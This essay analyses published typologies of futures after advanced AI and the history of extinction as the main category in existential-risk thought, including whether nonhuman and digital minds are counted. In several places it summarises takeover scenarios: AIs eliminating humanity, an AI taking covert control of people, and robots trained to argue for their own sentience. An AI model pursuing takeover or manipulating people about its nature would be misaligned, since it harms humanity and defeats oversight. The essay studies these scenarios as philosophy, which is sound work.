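# Why AI Outcome Typologies Center on Human Fates

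## What outcome typologies are and how they sort by human fate

An outcome typology divides the possible futures after advanced artificial intelligence (AI) into named categories, from about five to a few dozen. The names are often playful, such as "Zookeeper" or "Paperclipalypse". Authors name the futures so that readers can argue about which one they want, which one they fear and what policy would suit each.

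A typology differs from a forecast because its author need not assign probabilities to its categories. It also differs from a classification of opinions. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), for example, groups experts by whether they expect AI to give one actor dominance over all others, to escape control and end or permanently disempower humanity, or to take over much human work without remaking civilization.

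A typology assigns futures to categories using one or more sorting variables, such as whether humans survive. Everything else can vary within a category, so two enormously different futures may carry the same name.

Most published typologies sort outcomes by facts about humans. Globaia's interactive map *How It Could Go* plots 34 futures by how much control humans keep and how well they fare. *Investigating Alternative Futures* describes five worlds that might follow artificial superintelligence, two relatively desirable for humanity and three in which human survival would be difficult or impossible. A few typologies sort by value or sentience instead.

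Whether a human focus leaves out anything important depends on who else there is to consider, and discussing that requires three more terms. A moral patient is a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake, so cruelty to it wrongs the being itself and not just its owner. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A digital mind is a computer system that has, or might have, experiences or interests of its own. The term includes systems that nobody has shown to have an inner life, as well as uploads, the hypothetical software copies of human minds that appear in several of the futures below.

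### Describing humans and valuing humans

Anthropocentrism means putting humans at the center, and a scheme can do that in two ways. It is descriptively anthropocentric if its categories record facts about people. It is evaluatively anthropocentric if it rates futures as good or bad according to what happens to people, and counts other beings only through their effects on people. A table of countries by life expectancy is anthropocentric only in the descriptive sense, because someone can compile one and still believe that a dog's pain matters.

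A descriptive typology can easily become an evaluative one. Globaia introduces the vertical axis of its map as "how much wellbeing results", but the map's caption describes that axis as how well humans fare. The two descriptions are equivalent only if only humans have wellbeing, or if all other wellbeing rises and falls with theirs.

Human authorship alone doesn't make a scheme anthropocentric in either sense. If it did, the word would apply to every scheme ever written and couldn't distinguish one from another. Human authors have to use human concepts and can only act on values that humans hold, but they can value anything, including hens or a machine.

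Environmental ethicists have worked on these distinctions for longer than people who write about AI. Andrea Owe and Seth Baum drew on that work in a 2021 paper, which Baum summarizes in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Moral Consideration of Nonhumans in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. They distinguish ontological anthropocentrism, which concerns what humans are, from ethical anthropocentrism, which concerns who deserves moral consideration. They hold that humans are animals and part of nature. They define moral consideration of nonhumans as actively valuing them for their own sake, and they find no sound basis for restricting moral consideration to humans, though they leave open how much weight nonhumans should get. Ethical anthropocentrism is close to what this section calls evaluative anthropocentrism. Ontological anthropocentrism differs from the descriptive kind, because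 a person can make human survival the subject of a table without believing that humans stand apart from nature.

Owe and Baum also found no attention to nonhumans in 76 of 84 sets of AI ethics principles, 40 of 45 projects to develop artificial general intelligence, 38 of 44 chapters of the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* and 13 of 17 chapters of another anthology. In the two books, the chapters that did give nonhumans dedicated attention dealt with the moral status of AI, and none dealt with animals or ecosystems. The counts are from 2021 and cover ethics texts and research projects, not typologies. They make it likely that people who wrote typologies were working in a field where it was normal not to mention nonhumans, but they do not show that these people think nonhumans do not matter.

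### Survival, control and contentment

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Tegmark (2017) describes twelve "aftermath scenarios" for the millennia after the race to build human-level AI. In five of them, superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, shares the world with living people. In Libertarian Utopia, property rights keep the peace among humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligent machines. In Benevolent Dictator, an AI openly runs society by strict rules, and most people approve. In Protector God, a hidden AI steers people toward happiness while letting them feel in control. In Enslaved God, humans confine the AI and use it to produce technology and wealth. In Zookeeper, an AI keeps some humans, who lament their fate.

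In four scenarios, the development of superintelligence is held back. A Gatekeeper, itself superintelligent, exists only to prevent the creation of a rival. In 1984, a human surveillance state bans the research, and in Reversion, humanity returns to pre-technological life. Egalitarian Utopia abolishes property and guarantees everyone an income, which removes much of the incentive to build superintelligence. In the remaining three scenarios, humans die out. AIs get rid of humanity in Conquerors and replace it after a graceful exit in Descendants. In Self-destruction, humanity kills itself by other means before superintelligence exists.

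Four variables account for most of the sorting: whether superintelligence exists, whether humans exist, who is in control, and how humans experience the arrangement. The last matters more than one might expect. Benevolent Dictator, Protector God and Zookeeper all describe a free superintelligence with power over living humans, and Tegmark distinguishes them using the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of human needs. The Protector God attends to meaning and purpose, the Benevolent Dictator to education and fun, and the Zookeeper to food, safety and enough enrichment to keep its humans interesting to watch.

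Superintelligences are parties to the peace in Libertarian Utopia, and uploads live in both utopias. But none of the list's twelve one-line definitions depends on whether the machines are conscious or how their lives go.

The consequence is clearest in the two scenarios where AIs outlive humanity. In Conquerors, the AIs kill everyone, by a method that the victims may not even understand. In Descendants, they offer every human an adorable robotic child that learns from its parents and makes them proud, while a global one-child policy phases humanity out and the last people feel that they are the luckiest generation ever. Tegmark points out that over the billions of years that follow, the only difference between the two is how the last human generations are treated. In either scenario, the AIs might go on to build a civilization that humans would have found worthy, or they might make paper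 clips. Even the robotic children might not share human values, and might only be waiting for their parents to die happy before making paper clips. Each category therefore includes both a rich successor civilization and an empty one.

Tegmark recognized all of this, and his chapter covers much more than its list of names suggests. It opens with seven questions for the reader, including whether AIs should be conscious and whether to maximize positive experience, minimize suffering or leave the matter to sort itself out. Tegmark objects that people in Egalitarian Utopia treat apparently intelligent robots as slaves and assume they feel nothing. In discussing the Enslaved God, he considers whether the arrangement would be good for the AI and observes that "boxing" an AI could also be called solitary confinement. He considers several possible solutions. Designers might build an AI that enjoys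 its work, has no emotions or is not conscious at all, or they might let the AI spend most of its computing power on a pleasant inner world of its own.

Tegmark writes that if an unconscious AI broke out and eliminated humanity, the result would arguably be the worst scenario imaginable, a universe with nobody left to experience it. By that standard, whether the successors are conscious may be the most important fact about a future without humans, but the definitions of Conquerors and Descendants leave it out.

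The short definitions have also circulated without the discussion around them. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) reproduced them as a "quick cheatsheet" for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks. The cheatsheet includes the human fates in the twelve scenarios but omits Tegmark's doubts about the Enslaved God's state of mind. The institute also built a public poll, the *Superintelligence survey*, around Tegmark's book.

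### Whether civilization continues, and for whom it goes well

In 2023 the theoretical computer scientists Aaronson and Barak offered a shorter list in *Five Worlds of AI*. They took the format from Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 named five possible worlds based on how certain open problems in complexity theory and cryptography might turn out. Impagliazzo's worlds correspond to mutually exclusive mathematical conjectures, but Aaronson and Barak warn that theirs are extreme cases, that reality may be a mixture, and that humanity could move from one to another.

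The first division in the list is how far AI gets. In AI-Fizzle, progress stalls and AI ends up as something like nuclear power, useful but disappointing. If AI does not fizzle, the next branch in the flowchart is whether civilization recognizably continues. If it does, the outcome is Futurama or AI-Dystopia, which rest on similar technical assumptions. In Futurama, AI reduces poverty and widens access to food, healthcare and education. In AI-Dystopia, it extends surveillance, destroys jobs, enriches a tiny elite and takes away people's ability to refuse orders. If civilization does not recognizably continue, self-improving AIs amount to a new species. In Singularia they behave toward humans like benevolent gods, and in Paperclipalypse they cause human extinction through hostility or indifference.

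So benefit or harm to humans splits the list twice, once on each side of the flowchart. It also seems to be the more stable of the two variables. In the comments under the post, Aaronson suggested that the worlds lie on a continuum, so that Futurama taken far enough turns into Singularia, and AI-Dystopia taken far enough turns into Paperclipalypse. On that view, the technical boundary disappears at the extremes, but the boundary between good and bad for humans remains. When the physicist John Preskill asked where a world of cyborgs would fit, Aaronson placed it in Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one thinks of cyborg life as heaven, hell or neither.

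Some readers objected to this focus on humans. Isaac Grosof complained that Singularia and Paperclipalypse differ only in how future humans are treated. Grosof proposed instead that Singularia be any future in which some kind of beings have interesting, fulfilling and joyous lives, and Paperclipalypse any future in which nothing of the sort ever happens again. A commenter named fred remarked that a list of AI worlds ought to take the AIs' point of view as well, which would make the flowchart far deeper. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer most closely associated with warnings of AI doom, was arguing about a different claim, that a dangerous AI must have one weirdly specific goal. But his explanation of paper clips bears on Grosof's point. He wrote that they stood for outcomes without wonder even from "the most embracing cosmopolitan perspective on value". On that reading, a galaxy of happy, curious,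 empathetic aliens is not a paper-clip future, even with no humans in it. Aaronson and Barak define Paperclipalypse by human extinction, so under their definition it would still be one if the aliens were AIs that had wiped out humanity.

The list misses some distinctions among human fates too. Another commenter, Christopher, proposed a sixth world, "Suffocalypse", in which AI cares about people enough to keep them alive but not enough to treat them well, and makes them fight in a boxing ring forever or drugs them in tiny cages. This is not extinction, and it does not quite match AI-Dystopia, which has a human elite.

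### Human death as the condition of entry

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers only omnicide, which it defines as an event that kills all or almost all humans. Because human fate is the same in every future it covers, the taxonomy instead sorts them by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who: states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself.

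Each of the five resulting categories comes with a story. In the unintentional case, robots win legal rights, jobs and political office, solar panels replace farmland because they pay better, and people starve. In the case of states, automated "red lines" in rival drone fleets set off a chain of counterattacks that no leader can risk calling off. In the institutional case, a robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen for which it holds the vaccine. In the fourth story, individuals who want to end humanity rehearse the attack in simulated worlds until they have eliminated the failures. In the last, a social media AI obtains the source code of a far more capable system, the two take over, and they harvest people as building material once they no longer need them.

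Critch and Tsimerman define their categories to cover every omnicide, and they prevent overlap by assigning each event to the first category that fits. They count a killing as intentional even if the killers meant only some of the victims to die, in line with the legal doctrine of transferred intent. Tegmark's Self-destruction scenario includes a war in which two superpowers each release tiny drones programmed to spare only their own side, and nobody survives. Under Critch and Tsimerman's rules, this would count as intentional omnicide by states. Tegmark's Descendants scenario, in which humanity dies out gently, has no place in their taxonomy because they set aside extinction through infertility or falling birth rates.

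Their stories contain many machines that might be moral patients. In the unintentional case, people debate whether the robots are sentient, but many of the robots were trained or asked to argue that they are, which confuses the debate. The story ends with the humans dead, the machine economy running and the question unanswered, and it would belong to the same category whatever the answer was.

Unlike the other two, this taxonomy states its limits. A section on scope lists what it leaves out: solutions, falling birth rates, the benefits of AI, and every ethical issue apart from omnicide. It adds that many such issues are important and that leaving them out "is not an appraisal of their significance". The taxonomy is human-centered in what it describes, but it expressly draws no evaluative conclusion from that.

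### Five test worlds

A simple way to find out which differences a typology can register is to hold the human facts fixed, vary everything else, and see whether the category changes. Five invented futures will serve:

1. Humans are extinct and nothing conscious is left.
2. Humans are extinct and conscious AIs are living well.
3. Humans are thriving, and suffering digital minds serve them.
4. Humans are thriving, and intensive animal farming is expanding.
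5. Humans and other sentient beings are all thriving.

Worlds 1 and 2 are alike for humans, and so are worlds 3, 4 and 5. Whether the AIs in each world are conscious is an assumption. Establishing it would be hard, but that is a separate problem, because a typology can have a category for something nobody yet knows how to check. The table shows which category each world falls into. It leaves out AI-Fizzle, where advanced AI never arrives on a large scale.

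| Test world | Twelve aftermath scenarios | Five worlds of AI | Taxonomy of omnicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No humans, nothing conscious | Conquerors, Descendants or Self-destruction | Paperclipalypse, if AIs caused the extinction | Any of the five categories, if AI played a part in the killing |
| 2. No humans, conscious AIs living well | Conquerors or Descendants | Paperclipalypse, if AIs caused the extinction | Any of the five categories, if AI played a part in the killing |
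| 3. Thriving humans, suffering digital minds | Egalitarian Utopia or Enslaved God, among others | Futurama or Singularia | None |
| 4. Thriving humans, expanding animal farming | Any scenario in which humans do well | Futurama or Singularia | None |
| 5. Thriving humans and other beings | Any scenario in which humans do well | Futurama or Singularia | None |

In all three schemes, the empty universe can fall in the same category as the flourishing AI civilization. In the two schemes that cover good futures, the world of suffering digital servants can fall in the same category as the world in which everyone thrives. The taxonomy of omnicide correctly excludes worlds 3, 4 and 5, since nobody has killed humanity in them.

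These placements are not clear-cut. Whether a scenario fits world 3 depends largely on whether one uses Tegmark's definitions or the surrounding story. Tegmark introduces the Benevolent Dictator as free of the forms of suffering found in Libertarian Utopia, including the torture of an uploaded mind in a virtual world, which would seem to rule out world 3. But the dictator's rules serve to maximize human happiness, and that goal gives it no reason to spare a digital mind whose suffering doesn't reduce that happiness. The Enslaved God fits world 3 only if the captive AI suffers, and Tegmark allows that it might not. Tegmark also mentions broiler chickens in crowded, ammonia-filled sheds when discussing how people justify slavery, but no scenario's definition depends on what happens to animals.

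Aaronson and Barak come closest to world 3 in a single remark about the AI tools in Futurama: apart from a few fringe thinkers, "no one treats them as sentient". This describes only what people in that world believe. The fringe thinkers could be right, and if they are, Futurama is world 3.

Putting different worlds in one category matters because Aaronson and Barak base policy on their categories. If humanity knew it was headed for Singularia, they write, regulation would presumably be superfluous, except perhaps to speed AI up. That advice is sensible for world 5 but poor for a Singularia whose abundance comes from the labor of digital minds in distress, and the category doesn't distinguish between the two. The regulations they describe for Futurama aim to keep power dispersed and AI out of the hands of bad actors, but they would not protect the AIs if they turned out to need it.

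### Telling a choice from a blind spot

Merging some of the test worlds does not by itself make a typology defective. Every scheme leaves out most of what is true about a future, and one that captured every possible difference would need as many categories as there are futures. A human-centered restriction is a defensible choice if the author declares it and it serves the scheme's stated purpose. An undeclared omission is a blind spot if the scheme's own purpose or values give reason to correct it.

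These tests judge a scheme by its author's own aims and stated values, so readers who think only humans matter and readers who think all sentient beings matter can apply them and agree on the result. The drawback is that an author with narrow values passes by stating them openly, for example by saying that only human welfare counts, and sorting futures accordingly. The tests cannot settle whether that view is right, which is a question for moral philosophy.

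Some restrictions also fit neither definition. An author may declare a restriction that defeats the scheme's purpose, which is candid but not defensible. Or an author may not mention a restriction that the scheme's purpose and values give no reason to lift, in which case the fault is in failing to label it.

A statement of scope is useful only if it is specific. Critch and Tsimerman's is, because they aim to answer people who hear that AI could cause human extinction and ask "But how?", and describing the inner lives of the surviving machines would not help with that. Tegmark says his list is not exhaustive, and Aaronson and Barak say the same of theirs. That disclaimer could cover any omission, so it does not tell readers that the welfare of nonhumans has been left out.

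Tegmark's case is harder to judge for another reason. The chapter is meant to help readers work out what future they want, and its opening questions include conscious AI and suffering among the things they are to decide. Both this purpose and the values raised by those questions give reason to separate an empty universe from one full of experience. The chapter discusses that difference well and at length, so it is odd to call it a blind spot. But the list of twelve definitions, which is the part Conn reprinted, leaves it out, so the answer may depend on whether we are judging the chapter or the list.

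Readers can apply the tests without knowing why an author sorted by human fate, but explaining the habit requires knowing the author's motives, for which there is less evidence. Unless an author states a motive, readers can only infer it from the text. Tegmark wanted to cover "all the central hopes and fears expressed in the literature", which suggests that some of the human focus in his scenarios came from earlier writers. Aaronson and Barak wanted to make assumptions explicit and so ground the debate on the risks of AI, but they do not say whether they mean risks to humans only.

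Without such a statement, the same omission can have very different explanations. An author whose list has no category for suffering digital minds may think that machines will never feel anything, or that they might but don't count. The author may also expect a future that is good for people to be good for other beings, may be writing for readers who ask only about people, or may not know how to compare a machine's suffering with a person's. The list would look the same in every case, so choosing among these explanations requires other evidence.

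## How extinction became the main dividing line

Tegmark set out to cover hopes and fears already in the literature. In one branch of that literature, the study of existential risk, researchers had long treated human extinction as a disaster unlike any other. They took their central argument from a thought experiment about nuclear war and applied it to AI, where one of the experiment's assumptions may not hold.

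### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the 99 percent war, and later experiments confirmed that they do.

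Parfit's reason was that Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilization is only a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history were a single day, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second (5,000 years out of a billion is about 0.4 seconds). Survivors of the 99 percent war could in time resume that history, but nobody could after the 100 percent war. The philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes the passage at length in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) and builds on it.

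*Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the condition afterward. For someone who cares only about the process, a catastrophe gets worse as the death toll rises, and its badness levels off at the last death. For Parfit, the badness rises sharply at the last death, because that death rules out all later people and whatever they would have achieved.

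This reasoning doesn't depend on the survivors' biology. In Parfit's example, a nuclear war that kills everyone leaves no successors, so counting human deaths is enough to tell whether the future is lost. But an AI that kills everyone may survive, do science and spread into space, and whether the future is then lost depends on what the AI is like. Parfit seems to have had no special attachment to the human species. In the third volume of *On What Matters* (2017), he wrote of what "future humans, or supra-humans" might achieve, and of the "descendants or successors" who might live during the billions of years ahead.

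### Definitions wider than the species

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defined an existential risk as a threat that could wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or do drastic and permanent damage to its potential. This definition doesn't mention humans, but the next sentence describes an existential risk as one where "humankind as a whole is imperiled".

Bostrom then divided these risks into four groups, of which only the first, bangs, are extinctions by definition. In a bang, intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a sudden disaster. In a crunch, human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity, Bostrom's word for a society of technologically enhanced beings. In a shriek, posthumanity arrives but covers only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilization slowly loses the things we value.

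But the narrower idea was already present in how Bostrom classified AI. His list of bangs includes a badly programmed superintelligence that annihilates humankind, for example by turning the solar system into a giant calculating device to solve a mathematical problem. That machine is intelligent, comes from Earth and is still running after humankind is gone. The example belongs among the bangs only if the machine doesn't count as life, or if the end of humankind is enough to make the outcome a bang.

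The 2013 paper made the wider meaning explicit. It defined "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life, and "intelligent" as capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. Bostrom saw no reason to suppose that the biological concept of a species tracks what we have reason to value. If people changed themselves so much that they could no longer interbreed with present-day humans, that need not be a catastrophe, and permanently ruling out such a change might be one. Bostrom did count as a catastrophe a future in which machines without consciousness replace biological intelligence, since there would arguably be nobody to enjoy that future's wealth and capabilities. Animals do not meet the definition of intelligence, but Bostrom added in a footnote that if helping wild animals that suffer is an important value, a technologically mature civilization that failed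 to do so could count as a failure too.

Bostrom's largest estimates of what is at stake in human extinction also depend on counting beings that are not biologically human. If Earth supported a billion people for a billion years, there would be about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation. Bostrom's far larger figure of 10⁵² lives assumes that future minds will run mainly on computers.

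The philosopher Toby Ord put the word "humanity" back into the definition in *The Precipice* (2020), which defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord explains that this focus on humanity is not meant to rule out valuing nature, animals, any species that might succeed *Homo sapiens*, or beings on other worlds. The passage is quoted in *Existential risks are not just about humanity*, a post written for the research group Convergence Analysis. Ord focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. If they somehow give rise to new kinds of moral agents, Ord adds, "humanity" should include those agents.

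A moral agent, unlike a moral patient, must be able to act for moral reasons. Ord's "humanity" would therefore include a digital mind that could weigh right and wrong, but not one that could suffer without being able to reason morally. It also excludes animals such as hens, though Ord holds that the value of what humanity does depends partly on its effects on nonhumans.

As originally worded, these definitions distinguish among the five test worlds in ways the typologies do not. World 1, with no humans and nothing conscious, is a catastrophe under both definitions. World 2, where conscious AIs live well after humans are gone, need not be a catastrophe under either, as long as the AIs are intelligent in Bostrom's sense and moral agents in Ord's. World 3, where suffering digital minds serve thriving humans, could be a catastrophe if the arrangement were permanent and bad enough.

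### From lost potential to extinction

The breadth is hard to keep in practice because nobody can observe a civilization's potential, meaning the value it could still create, or be sure that this potential is permanently lost. Bostrom acknowledged part of the problem in 2013, when two of his four classes of existential risk required a value judgment: those in which an advanced civilization turns out badly flawed or is later ruined. The other two, human extinction and permanent stagnation, have purely descriptive criteria. Torres went further in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (2015), arguing that no facts could settle a dispute over how to measure potential between someone who wants technology to take us beyond human nature and someone who wants a return to hunting and gathering.

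The introduction to *The Precipice* calls extinction "the most obvious way" to destroy humanity's entire potential and immediately adds that there are others. Extinction makes a good dividing line because people can recognize it as such a loss without the judgment that less obvious cases require. Its probability is also easier to estimate and to put in a headline. But that estimate is misleading when people report it as the risk of all outcomes that would destroy humanity's potential.

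In a 2013 paper, Bostrom called estimates of 10–20 percent total existential risk this century fairly typical, and supported them in a footnote with two probabilities of human extinction. The first, 19 percent, was the median answer in an informal poll of mostly academic experts. The second, 9.5 percent, follows from the 0.1 percent a year that the British government's Stern Review on climate change used in its economic calculations. Both figures leave out stagnation and flawed futures, so at best they give a lower bound on total existential risk.

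Others have made the opposite substitution. In the article on health care ethics, Torres gives estimates of roughly 16 to 30 percent for the probability of human extinction this century and cites *The Precipice* as one of two sources. Ord's figure of one in six matches the low end of that range, but it is the chance of an existential catastrophe within 100 years, as AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) correctly reported. Extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe. Torres has written at length about the ambiguity of "human extinction" and got the distinction right in another article of the same year, *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), so the two must be easy to confuse, even for a specialist.

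In Torres's reading, the narrow sense of "existential risk" was the more common one by 2015. At the time, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk defined its subject on its website as threats to the existence of our entire species. Bostrom had observed in 2013 that most discussion of existential risk dealt only with extinction.

Extinction became the main dividing line partly because broader definitions are awkward to word. The Convergence Analysis post tries a version of Ord's definition that explicitly covers humanity's descendants and every morally valuable outcome, but keeps Ord's wording because the alternative is longer, perhaps "weirder" sounding and perhaps less emotionally resonant. The post also considers dropping humanity and referring to the potential for value in the universe. Under that definition, the destruction of everything humans could become might not count as a catastrophe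 if aliens or some later species were going to create value anyway. These are sensible reasons for keeping the definition short, but the qualifications then stay in an explanatory passage, and people who repeat the definition can easily leave them out.

### The 2023 statement and "p(doom)"

On May 30, 2023, the research organization Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement urging the world to make it a priority to reduce "the risk of extinction from AI", along with other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field. The statement leaves out potential and does not specify whose extinction is meant. CNN, among others, took it to mean human extinction, which is the natural reading given the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war.

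Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, argued that some notable signatories had a broad definition of the term in mind, under which *Homo sapiens* could disappear forever without "human extinction" having happened, so long as suitable successors remained. In support, Torres quoted Bostrom, Ord and the Google co-founder Larry Page, who called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Torres makes a good case that the word is ambiguous, but a less convincing one about what the signatories wanted, since the quotations come from other works and Torres grants that not every signatory shares the outlook. Accepting a definition that allows for replacement also doesn't show that someone wants humans to be replaced.

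People who discuss AI risk often state a "p(doom)", their personal probability that AI will end in catastrophe, but readers can't tell from the number alone which catastrophe they mean. In the article on superintelligence, Torres reports that Yudkowsky puts the probability of annihilation above 95 percent and that Ord gives about a one in ten chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe within 100 years. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Ord's includes catastrophes that people survive.

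The ambiguity matters a good deal to anyone concerned with animals. The forum essay *Human extinction's impact on non-human animals remains largely underexplored* describes asking acquaintances in AI safety about the "doom" scenarios that experts such as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio endorse. It found no estimate of what share would end all biological sentience and what share would only take control away from humans. Yudkowsky's scenarios do point to the end of all animal sentience, but the question seems to be open for most other people's estimates of doom.

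In March 2025 the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, held an *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025) about a single statement comparing "reducing the chance of our extinction" with "increasing the value of futures where we survive". Participants disputed whom "our" covers, but on the ordinary reading neither option includes work on the value of a future without humans. The day before the event began, one person asked on the forum how likely an existential catastrophe would be to wipe out all animal sentience, and received two comments.

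### Three different events

In the 2023 article, Torres distinguishes three kinds of human extinction. Terminal extinction means that *Homo sapiens* dies out forever. Final extinction means that it also leaves no successors. Normative extinction means that it leaves successors that lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. An AI that kills everyone and fills the universe with paper clips causes terminal extinction but not final extinction, because the AI itself is the successor. It also causes normative extinction if, as most people assume, such an AI would lack whatever makes a future valuable. Tegmark's Descendants scenario is a terminal extinction too, and whether it is also a normative one depends on facts about the robotic children that the scenario's definition leaves open.

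Torres had shown with counterexamples in 2015 that neither the narrow definition nor the broad one is satisfactory. Suppose that humans evolve over millions of years into a wiser and kinder species. Under the narrow definition, in which existential risk means the end of *Homo sapiens*, this improvement is an existential catastrophe. Now suppose that the uploaded mind of a religious extremist copies itself, becomes superintelligent, destroys humanity, and then colonizes the cosmos and flourishes. Under the broad definition, in which existential risk concerns all intelligent life from Earth, this is not an existential catastrophe. Torres tentatively proposed defining the threatened group as the current population or any future population that we care about. This handles both cases, but people who care about different beings will disagree about what counts as an existential catastrophe.

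All of these distinctions take humans as the starting point and concern who comes after them. An outcome typology might also need to distinguish human extinction from the end of intelligent life that originated on Earth and from the end of sentient life on Earth. Humans die out in every row of the table below, and the rows cover all four combinations of whether the other two events occur. "Intelligent" has Bostrom's meaning, and machines count as life.

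| How humans die out | Does intelligent life from Earth end? | Does sentient life on Earth end? |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills humans and spares other animals | Yes, unless another intelligent species evolves | No |
| An unconscious AI takes over and leaves no animals alive | No | Yes |
| A conscious AI takes over | No | No |
| A cosmic event sterilizes the planet | Yes | Yes |

The first row has received little attention, and the forum essay on animals is mostly about such futures. Earth may stay habitable for animals for hundreds of millions of years. Some of the higher estimates put the number of sentient animals alive at any time at around 10¹⁸, excluding mites and nematodes. If humans vanished, so would factory farms and animal laboratories. Wild populations might grow, though perhaps not by much. The essay cites a very cautious estimate by the writer Brian Tomasik that humans have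 reduced them by about 5 or 10 percent. Another species might eventually develop technology and start farming animals again.

The essay describes itself as a draft by someone who gives most weight to intense suffering, and it leaves out digital minds and space colonization. Its author became less certain about whether human extinction would make things better or worse for other animals. It also says that earlier writing on the subject repeatedly and mistakenly treats a risk to humans and a risk to all sentient life as the same thing.

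### One category or the main axis

Extinction is clearer than most alternative categories because a reader can usually tell whether a described future has people in it. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, notes that global catastrophic risks "lack a single crisp definition" and that only some of them would lead to extinction. Extinction does have borderline cases, though they are marginal in a list of five or twelve futures. It is unclear whether uploads are human, and a population that has fallen too low may be doomed while its last members are still alive. *'Humanity'* distinguishes the species from humanity using a case described by the philosopher Johann Frick, in which the species survives but much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost.

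Extinction is also irreversible. Bostrom defines the other existential catastrophes as permanent too, but their permanence is much harder to establish. He noted that describing a permanent collapse of civilization requires explaining why recovery would never happen. With extinction, the only recovery left to rule out is the remote chance that another intelligent species evolves.

Another reason is broad moral agreement. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom found reasons to prevent existential catastrophe in utilitarianism, loyalty to the shared project of human history, people's preferences, duties to ancestors and descendants, and theology. For extinction, Torres describes a "consensus view" that it would be bad at least insofar as it caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will. Even most of those who think an empty world would be better accept this. The philosopher David Benatar approves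 of humanity dying out through voluntary childlessness but not through killing. One of the few exceptions is the Gaia Liberation Front, a fringe group that advocates killing everyone with engineered pathogens.

The agreement that extinction would be bad extends little beyond cases where people are killed. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest conceivable crime, while Jan Narveson, also a utilitarian, saw nothing bad in it. In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) argued that from an impersonal perspective it does not matter exactly when humanity disappears, although people have good personal reasons to want successors. Most of the extinctions in typologies of AI futures are violent, so a category for human extinction is still easy to defend.

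Making extinction the main axis requires the stronger claim that the difference between futures with and without humans matters more than the differences within each group. Parfit's argument supports that claim for nuclear war but not for AI. World 1, where nothing conscious is left, and world 2, where conscious AIs live well, both lack humans, yet they may differ by a billion years or more of worthwhile history. Parfit saw the same kind of gap between a war that kills 99 percent of people and one that kills everyone. Futures with humans also differ greatly, and Bostrom considered permanent stagnation and flawed futures comparable in seriousness to extinction. Someone who cares only about how people die would divide the futures differently again, putting Tegmark's violent Conquerors far from his gentle Descendants.

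Human survival comes first for people who value *Homo sapiens* for its own sake, but it can also come first for people who do not. Ord argued that if humans are the only beings able to notice and correct moral mistakes, their survival keeps every other question open, including how animals and digital minds will fare. Bostrom similarly argued for preserving humanity's options while we are unsure what is valuable.

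This is a serious defense of the axis, and it does not assume that only humans matter. It does assume that no other moral agent would take humanity's place, though Ord's wording allows for a replacement and advanced AI makes one realistic. It also assumes that the surviving humans could still change course, which they could not do if their world were permanently committed to the suffering of its digital servants. A typology based on this defense would first sort futures by whether they contain moral agents who are free to correct mistakes, and would treat human survival as evidence that they do. Neither Tegmark's twelve definitions nor Aaronson and Barak's flowchart does this.

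## What authors assume about whose lives count

Ord defends human survival on the grounds that humans can correct moral mistakes, an argument that would hold even if humans mattered no more than other beings. Many people hold the simpler view that humans may put humans first. Some defend this as loyalty to one's own kind, some as a duty to the people who exist now, and some as the right of humans to decide their own future. These arguments support different schemes and lead to different judgments about some of the five test worlds.

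### Loyalty to one's own kind

The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *The Human Prejudice*, defends favoring humans without claiming that they have cosmic importance. He thinks there is no cosmic point of view from which humanity could be judged significant or insignificant. We have only our own point of view, and he finds it hardly surprising that human beings matter more to us.

Critics call the preference for humans speciesism and compare it to racism and sexism. Williams replies that racists and sexists, when they had to justify themselves, made false claims about their victims' intelligence or character, whereas people who hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building send help for that reason alone. They don't mention language or culture, and Williams doubts that these would justify the preference, since it is hard to see what literature has to do with whether humans may eat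 other animals. Williams admits that this difference doesn't prove the preference isn't a prejudice. A critic could answer that a prejudice with no reasons behind it is especially deep.

Williams also questions the critics' alternatives, which are usually properties such as self-awareness or rationality. If those properties matter because we value them, then humans can matter for the same reason, since we value humans too. If they matter because the world is simply better for containing them, the critics are relying on the cosmic point of view again. Williams is just as suspicious of the ideal observer, an imaginary figure who takes in all suffering impartially and whom some utilitarians use as a guide. He argues that anyone who really took on all the suffering in the world, even for a few seconds, would find it unendurable and want to annihilate the planet.

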